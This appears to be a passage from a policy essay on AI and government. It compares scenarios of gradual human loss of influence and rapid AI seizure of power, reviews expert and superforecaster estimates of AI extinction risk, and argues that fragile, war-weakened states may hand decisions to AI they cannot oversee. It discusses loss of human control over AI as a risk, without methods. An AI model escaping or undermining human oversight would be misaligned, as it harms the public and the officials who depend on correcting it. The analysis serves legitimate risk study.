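Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about the pace of change fits public administration well so far, but it fits programming less well, because AI has already changed that work a great deal. It also applies better to organisations than to individuals, since someone who wants to appeal against a parking fine needs only a phone. If individuals adopt AI quickly while offices adopt it slowly, governments could face repeated surges in demand even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the overall pace.

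The scenarios of gradual loss of influence, reactive adaptation and normal technology predict almost the same events for 2027 and 2028: regular elections, modest improvements in services and an occasional scandal. A quiet few years would therefore be evidence against a rapid seizure of power, but only weak evidence against the view that people are slowly losing influence.

More specific observations could distinguish these possibilities. If an agency's AI system fails and staff take over within a day, people are still in control, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If nobody can do the work without the system, the agency depends on it, which is closer to gradual loss of influence. If each surge takes longer to clear than the one before, governments are not adapting well enough, and the state is weakening.

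### Where the probabilities come from

No one has tested a probability for any of the five scenarios against a record of similar forecasts. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives no such probability. It says AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate sharply by 2030. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may choose measures that don't work, while those that wait for strong evidence may act too late.

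Surveys produce numerical estimates, but mostly for the most extreme outcomes. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. When they asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer was 5 percent. When they asked other respondents for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, the median was 10 percent. The second outcome is only one way for the first to occur, so it can't be more likely. Because the answers depend so much on wording, they suggest serious concern but don't measure the risk.

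The question also combined two of the endpoints that Sienicki and Sienicki say should be kept separate. People could permanently lose their influence and still be alive and prosperous. A respondent who answered 5 percent could have assigned almost all of that probability to either outcome.

In a forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record on short-term political questions, gave 0.38 percent. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between their estimates. The superforecasters' record lends weight to their estimate, but it comes from questions that resolved within a year or two, and nobody can check a forecast of extinction against past cases.

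Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. That is a fair criticism of using 5 percent or 0.38 percent in a cost-benefit calculation. But governments still have to make decisions without reliable estimates, and some measures make sense across a wide range of possible risks. For example, keeping staff who can work without AI would help in at least four of the five scenarios and would cost little compared with rebuilding an agency.

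The most useful estimates would be about less dramatic outcomes, such as whether average waiting times for disability benefits will double by 2029. A survey could ask officials how likely this is in their country, and researchers could later compare the answers with what happened. At present, few forecasts of outcomes with good historical data account for AI. The AI forecasts that attract the most attention are about outcomes for which there is no data.

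### Fragile states

The risk is much higher in some countries than in others, which averages across 160 countries don't show. In Goldstone and his co-authors' test, instability began in about 7 percent of the country-years with a warning and 0.3 percent of those without one. If AI raised every country's yearly risk by half, the ten-year risk would rise from about 3 percent to 4 percent for a stable country and from 52 percent to 67 percent for a fragile one. Most of the extra crises would therefore happen in countries that already have weak governments, but most research on AI and government concerns rich countries.

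Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine conflicts other than direct war between great powers, such as civil wars and proxy wars. They cite a count of 61 active conflicts involving a state in 2024, the highest since records began in 1946. A long war kills or drives away officials and leaves the rest with too much to do. Kempkey et al. argue that a government weakened in this way has a strong incentive to let AI replace people in intelligence, coordination and decision-making. Such a government is also the least able to notice when an AI system is wrong or out of control.

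Armed groups can also adopt technology quickly. Kempkey and colleagues report that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. They attribute the spread so far to human skill, not AI. But the rise illustrates how fast a group without procurement rules can change its methods, while a police force may need years to obtain a defence.

Their paper treats the path from conflict to losing control of AI as the most speculative of the three risks it covers. All its judgements assume that weaker states and armed groups will get access to highly capable systems. Its ratings, such as "likely" or "a realistic possibility", express confidence that a risk will increase, not the size of the increase, so a risk rated "highly likely" to increase might go from 1 percent to 1.1 percent.

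The paper also makes the main counter-argument, that the effect could be much smaller or even reversed if AI helps officials instead of replacing them and people can still oversee it and step in. A ministry with three trained accountants has more to gain from a system that checks invoices than one with 3,000.

Togo offers some evidence for this. When the pandemic began in 2020, the government wanted to send money to its poorest people but had no up-to-date register of who they were. Researchers helped it find them by using machine learning on satellite images and mobile-phone records. Emily Aiken and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2022 that this method wrongly left out 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government had considered, but made 9 to 35 percent more of these errors than a full register of households would have. The method was a good substitute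 for information the state lacked, though it could not reach people without a phone. Togo was also at peace in most of its territory, and a government fighting a civil war might not be able to do the same.

Replacing staff is especially dangerous where public jobs help keep the peace. After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the American-led administration dissolved the Iraqi army and dismissed many members of the ruling party from government posts. Hundreds of thousands of people lost their income and status, and some joined the insurgency. A fragile state that automated its ministries to save money could create a similar group of skilled people with a grievance. The same software might strengthen the state if it instead helped those officials collect taxes and pay salaries on time.
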